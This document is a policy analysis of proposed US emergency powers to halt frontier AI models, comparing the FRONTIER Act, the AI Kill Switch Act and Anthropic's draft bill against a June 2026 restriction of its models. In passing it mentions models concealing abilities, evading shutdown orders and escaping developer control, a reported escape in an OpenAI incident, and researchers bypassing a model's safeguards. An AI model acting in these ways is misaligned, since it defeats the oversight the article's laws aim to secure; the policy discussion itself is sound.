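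Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only one action since then, the bill's referral to two House committees. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

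### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model helping someone build a biological or cyber weapon in a way that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

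These criteria would rule out an order based on a chatbot's opinion of the president. They still leave much to judgment, because the risk need only be "foreseeable and material", and nobody can measure the chance that a model will contribute to fifty deaths.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the Secretary explained in writing why the danger was too imminent to wait for these steps. The order would have to state its preliminary basis, the conditions for lifting it and any repair that would remove the danger. It would last at most 45 days. The Secretary could not issue another over the same conduct unless the facts had materially changed.

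Keeping the model offline for longer would require a final order, with a written finding setting out the facts and the main reasons. A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that date. The Secretary would have to lift any order once the developer met the stated conditions or the danger passed, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it.

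A developer would have ten days after receiving a provisional order to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The government would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The developer could see everything the Secretary relied on, and the bill makes no exception for classified material, though officials would probably resist disclosing it. But the Secretary would also choose the hearing officer and make the final decision, so the hearing could correct a mistake but would do little to protect a developer the Secretary wanted to punish.

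A developer could challenge an order only after the Secretary had issued a final one, and only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court would then apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test and set a timetable within ten days. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A retaliation claim probably falls outside the exception, because it alleges that an official misused a valid power to punish speech. A judge might still hear one, because the Supreme Court usually demands very clear wording before it reads a statute as barring constitutional claims. Otherwise, a Secretary could take a critic's model offline for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend it in court.

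Four congressional committees would receive every order and the basis for it within three days, and the Secretary would report to them twice a year on how the power is used. The Secretary would also have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with some redactions, but not provisional orders.

The bill's rule on technical evidence also has a gap. Before making a finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the Secretary has already published. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary who wanted to avoid this constraint could publish none.

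### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's House bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). All three officials serve the same president, so the consultation might improve the technical judgment but would add little independence. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and sets penalties of up to $20 million a day. It would also require those companies to build the technical means to shut down their models.

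Its possible triggers include a model that conceals its abilities or evades a shutdown order, a loss of control, and conduct that leads to at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Investigators can count deaths and read a system's logs, so an official would have less room to invent a danger than under a test that relies on forecasts. But the government should act before ten people have died. More incidents would also qualify under the lower figures, which would give the Secretary more opportunities to pursue one company and overlook another.

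### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16, and the company confirmed that it had been circulating the draft in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by petitioning a federal court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk, with the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act of 50 casualties or $1 billion. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

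Anthropic has an obvious interest in such safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* pointed out that the company was suing the Pentagon and preparing to sell shares to the public when it first proposed this power in June. Anthropic has good reason to fear political enforcement, but it would also save a great deal of money if officials found it hard to stop its models for any reason, political or not.

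Anthropic's objections may already have affected a Senate bill. Semafor reported that a proposal by Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Sources told the congressional news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk. Anthropic wanted the bill to require companies to disclose their risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power.

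Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft within days. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the judge would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. The wording is indeed one-sided, although government lawyers would certainly raise the omitted harm themselves. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today.

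In June, Anthropic wanted state laws to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal, according to Quartz (2026). Critics of the draft think it falls well short of that standard. Hashim, however, says its provisions on companies' security and on models that escape containment are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, promised to revise the provisions on state law. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he defended the role of the courts, saying that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". He compared the procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies that under workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order before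 the employer even knows about the case. He sees this as shutting things down first and arguing later, and wants the same for AI models. His example also suggests that going to a judge first need not be slow, if the judge can issue a temporary order on the government's evidence alone.

### The order of June 12 under each proposal

Suppose the FRONTIER Act had been in force on Friday, June 12, 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Suppose also that he had acted under section 8 of the Act, and that Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the following Monday.

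| Date | What the bill would have required |
|---|---|
| June 12 | Lutnick serves a provisional order with its basis and the conditions for lifting it. If he gave no notice, he explains why in writing |
| June 15 | Last day to send the order to four congressional committees. Anthropic asks for a hearing |
| July 15 | Last day for Lutnick to decide after the hearing |
| July 22 | The provisional order lapses unless he has replaced it with a final one |
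| About October 20 | A final order issued on July 22 lapses unless he renews it |

If no one had requested a hearing, the provisional order could have lasted until July 27. Lutnick lifted the last controls on June 30, so the bill's time limits alone would not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner. Section 8 allows orders about "categories of persons", so he could also have restricted foreigners again, and Anthropic would probably still have cut off everyone.

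The written reasons would have made more difference. The two sides still disagree about how much chance Anthropic had to fix the model first, and Lutnick would have had to explain in writing why he denied it more time, which would have been useful evidence. He would also have had to say on the first day what would satisfy him, which outsiders still do not know. Anthropic could then have started on the right repair that weekend, which is the most likely way the bill would have shortened the outage.

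Under the bill, Congress would have received the order by Monday, along with its stated basis and any technical assessment that Lutnick had prepared. Instead, four members had to send him a list of questions. An assessment dated before the order would have been strong evidence that his stated basis was not a pretext.

A hearing would have forced some discussion of Anthropic's rivals. Help with a cyber weapon counts under the bill only if it "is not publicly available". Anthropic could have used its tests of rival models to argue that the help was already available. Lutnick could have pointed to another part of the definition, which excludes only information the public can get from sources other than general-purpose AI models. He could also have argued, as an administration official did, that Fable could do much more than Amazon's researchers had got it to do. Either argument would have been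 easier to judge with the government's evidence available.

Under the bill, no judge would have reviewed the order during those 18 days, and perhaps none ever would have, since Lutnick never needed a final order. The bill could therefore leave a developer worse off than existing law does. Anthropic could have brought a retaliation claim against Commerce immediately, as it did against the Pentagon, but it chose to negotiate. If the outage had continued into the autumn, the bill would have helped, because a final order would have had to pass the arbitrary-and-capricious test, from which export controls are exempt.

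Under Anthropic's draft, Fable would have stayed online until the government persuaded a judge to order it offline. Commerce would have presented Amazon's findings and its own evaluation, and Anthropic would have responded with its tests of other models. Based on the evidence now public, a judge who did not have to defer to officials would probably have refused to withdraw the model from every customer, though secret evidence might have changed that. If officials were right that the technique gave users access to the model's full hacking abilities, attackers could have used it during the court case.

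The AI Kill Switch Act fits the June case poorly. Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards, but nobody reported that the model had hidden its abilities, resisted a shutdown or harmed anyone. To use the triggers that Politico listed, an official would have had to stretch the meaning of "loss of control" to include the bypass. The decision would also have belonged to the Secretary of Homeland Security, with Lutnick only advising. The triggers fit OpenAI's Hugging Face incident much better, because the models in that case escaped.

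### Whether officials could use another law

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If an official used another law for that reason, the order would be unenforceable and the developer could sue immediately. This is one of the bill's best safeguards, but whether it applies depends on why the official acted.

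In June, Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. That is an ordinary reason for an export control, so he could have sent much the same letter with the FRONTIER Act in force. The clause covers any action taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of a catastrophic risk, and Anthropic could have tried to show that his real reason was fear of a huge cyberattack. Officials' remarks to reporters about the model's hacking abilities would have supported that argument, but courts are reluctant to question an official's stated reason.

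A Secretary who calls a danger catastrophic must give conditions for lifting the order, offer a hearing and report to Congress. This creates a bad incentive, because the Secretary can try to avoid all three duties by describing the same danger as an export risk.

The clause would not have protected Anthropic from the Pentagon either, because officials said they feared sabotage, which is a different risk from mass casualties. It would also do little about informal requests like the one that delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

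Anthropic's draft is unclear on the same point. Stanciuc reports that the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If Cimino is right, Commerce could avoid the judge by sending another export letter.

Congress could close most of the gap by making the procedure depend on what an order does. Export law could still govern a restriction aimed at named customers or countries. But any order that in practice takes a model away from American customers would have to follow the procedure in section 8, whatever reason the official gave.

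### Who licenses and pays the evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would also create a source of technical evidence outside the government. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed to assess how they handle catastrophic risks. The IVO would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Dated reports from outside experts would make it harder for a Secretary to invent or deny a danger.

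An Under Secretary for AI Security would license the IVOs. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, without the Senate confirmation that most under secretaries need, and could presumably dismiss the official too. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to achieve "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, meaning levels at which a model's benefits outweigh its risks. That judgement is open to dispute, so a hostile official could use it to punish an IVO for clearing a critic's model, which could deter other IVOs from doing the same. Expert panels would advise on licences, but the official could overrule them.

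The Under Secretary could also burden a developer by demanding extra assessments at any time, for reasons as broad as monitoring "significant changes in risk", or favour a friendly one by raising the revenue and spending thresholds until it no longer met them. Raising the thresholds would at least require public notice and comment, and the change could not take effect for 180 days.

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their own IVOs. The bill bars developers from tying an annual compliance auditor's fee to the result, but it leaves detailed conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, made a related criticism of Anthropic's draft, which lets evaluators certify themselves. He expects them to compete by offering the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act's licensing should limit this,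 but a developer could still look for the most lenient licensed IVO.

That would be regulatory capture more than partisan favouritism, but it would still weaken the defence against favouritism, because a judge could put little trust in a report from an assessor the developer had picked for leniency. Congress could have IVOs assigned by lot and paid from a common fund. The draw would have to be public, or officials could steer it.

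An IVO's warning might also achieve nothing, because the Secretary would have to receive it "for consideration" but would not have to act on it or explain a decision not to act. The Secretary could therefore easily favour a friend by ignoring a warning about the friend's model. Requiring the Secretary to answer in writing within a week, with a copy to the four committees, would at least leave a record.

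### Federal suits that block state suits

State attorneys general could also receive the IVOs' reports and sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. This would give the law many enforcers, whereas the TikTok law and California's SB 53 have one each. The bill would also limit state regulation, and Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53 as one of the laws targeted.

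But once the US Attorney General sued, no state could start its own suit over the same violations while the federal one continued, and any existing state suit would pause. The pause would end if the federal case were dismissed without a binding decision on the merits. These limits have a sensible purpose, since a developer should not have to defend itself against dozens of states over one late report, particularly when some attorneys general have used their powers against companies whose speech they disliked.

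If state claims are paused during a federal case, an Attorney General who favours a company could protect it by suing first, moving slowly and settling on lenient terms. States beat Live Nation at trial after the Justice Department had settled. Under such a rule, their claims would have been on hold, and a settlement entered as a binding judgment might have ended them. Congress could let a judge lift the pause when the federal case stalls, and give the states a say before the court approves a settlement.

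State lawsuits would not help much in an emergency. States could sue for penalties and to make a developer follow the bill's reporting and assessment rules, but only the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order against a model.

### Speed against procedure

A safeguard that applies before an order is issued delays the response when the danger is real. If testers discovered at noon that a public model would give anybody a working attack on hospital networks, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary order the model offline that afternoon. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would first have to prepare a case and find a judge, which might take a day or a week. The delay would matter even more with an open-weight model due for release that evening, because nobody could recall it once it was out.

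Unjustified orders also do harm. Customers lose a tool they depend on, and foreign buyers learn that the US government can switch it off. Mowshowitz favours shutting models down first, but he thinks the June order permanently damaged relations with allies and the reliability of American technology. In July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly asked US diplomats to counter talk of an American "kill switch".

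Even so, a company can recover from a few days offline more easily than hospitals can from a large attack, so officials should be able to act before a judge has ruled. This argument weakens as the days pass. By the second week, the government has had time to organise its evidence, and urgency is no longer a good reason to keep it from a judge.

Several of the safeguards take almost no time. An official who knows why a model is dangerous can write down the reasons within an hour. Telling the developer how to get the order lifted speeds up the repair, and Congress receives its copy afterwards. The main disagreement is over how long a model should stay offline before an independent reviewer examines the evidence. The FRONTIER Act allows up to 45 days, which is far longer than urgency can justify.

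A better rule would let the order take effect immediately but expire after, say, seven days unless a judge extended it. The judge would only have to decide whether the government had enough evidence to keep the model offline for a few more weeks, not whether the model was safe. Judge Lin needed more than a week to suspend the Pentagon's measures, but she had to consider several statutes and a constitutional claim. Congress should also state plainly that a developer can bring a retaliation claim from the first day of the order.

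The FRONTIER Act does not require the Secretary to examine any other developer's model before or after issuing an order. Congress could require the Secretary to test comparable models for the same flaw within a week of issuing an order and give the judge the results. In June, such tests would have helped show whether Fable was unusually dangerous or officials had singled out Anthropic. The tests would take days, so they should be done after the order is issued to avoid delaying it.

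A power to shut down a model within hours also lets officials pressure a developer by threatening to use it. Mowshowitz takes this risk seriously. The bill's safeguards apply to orders, so they would not cover a developer that gives in after a phone call. Congress could require officials to log any request to delay or withdraw a model and send the log to the committees. An official acting on a grudge might omit the call, but the developer would have its own record of it.
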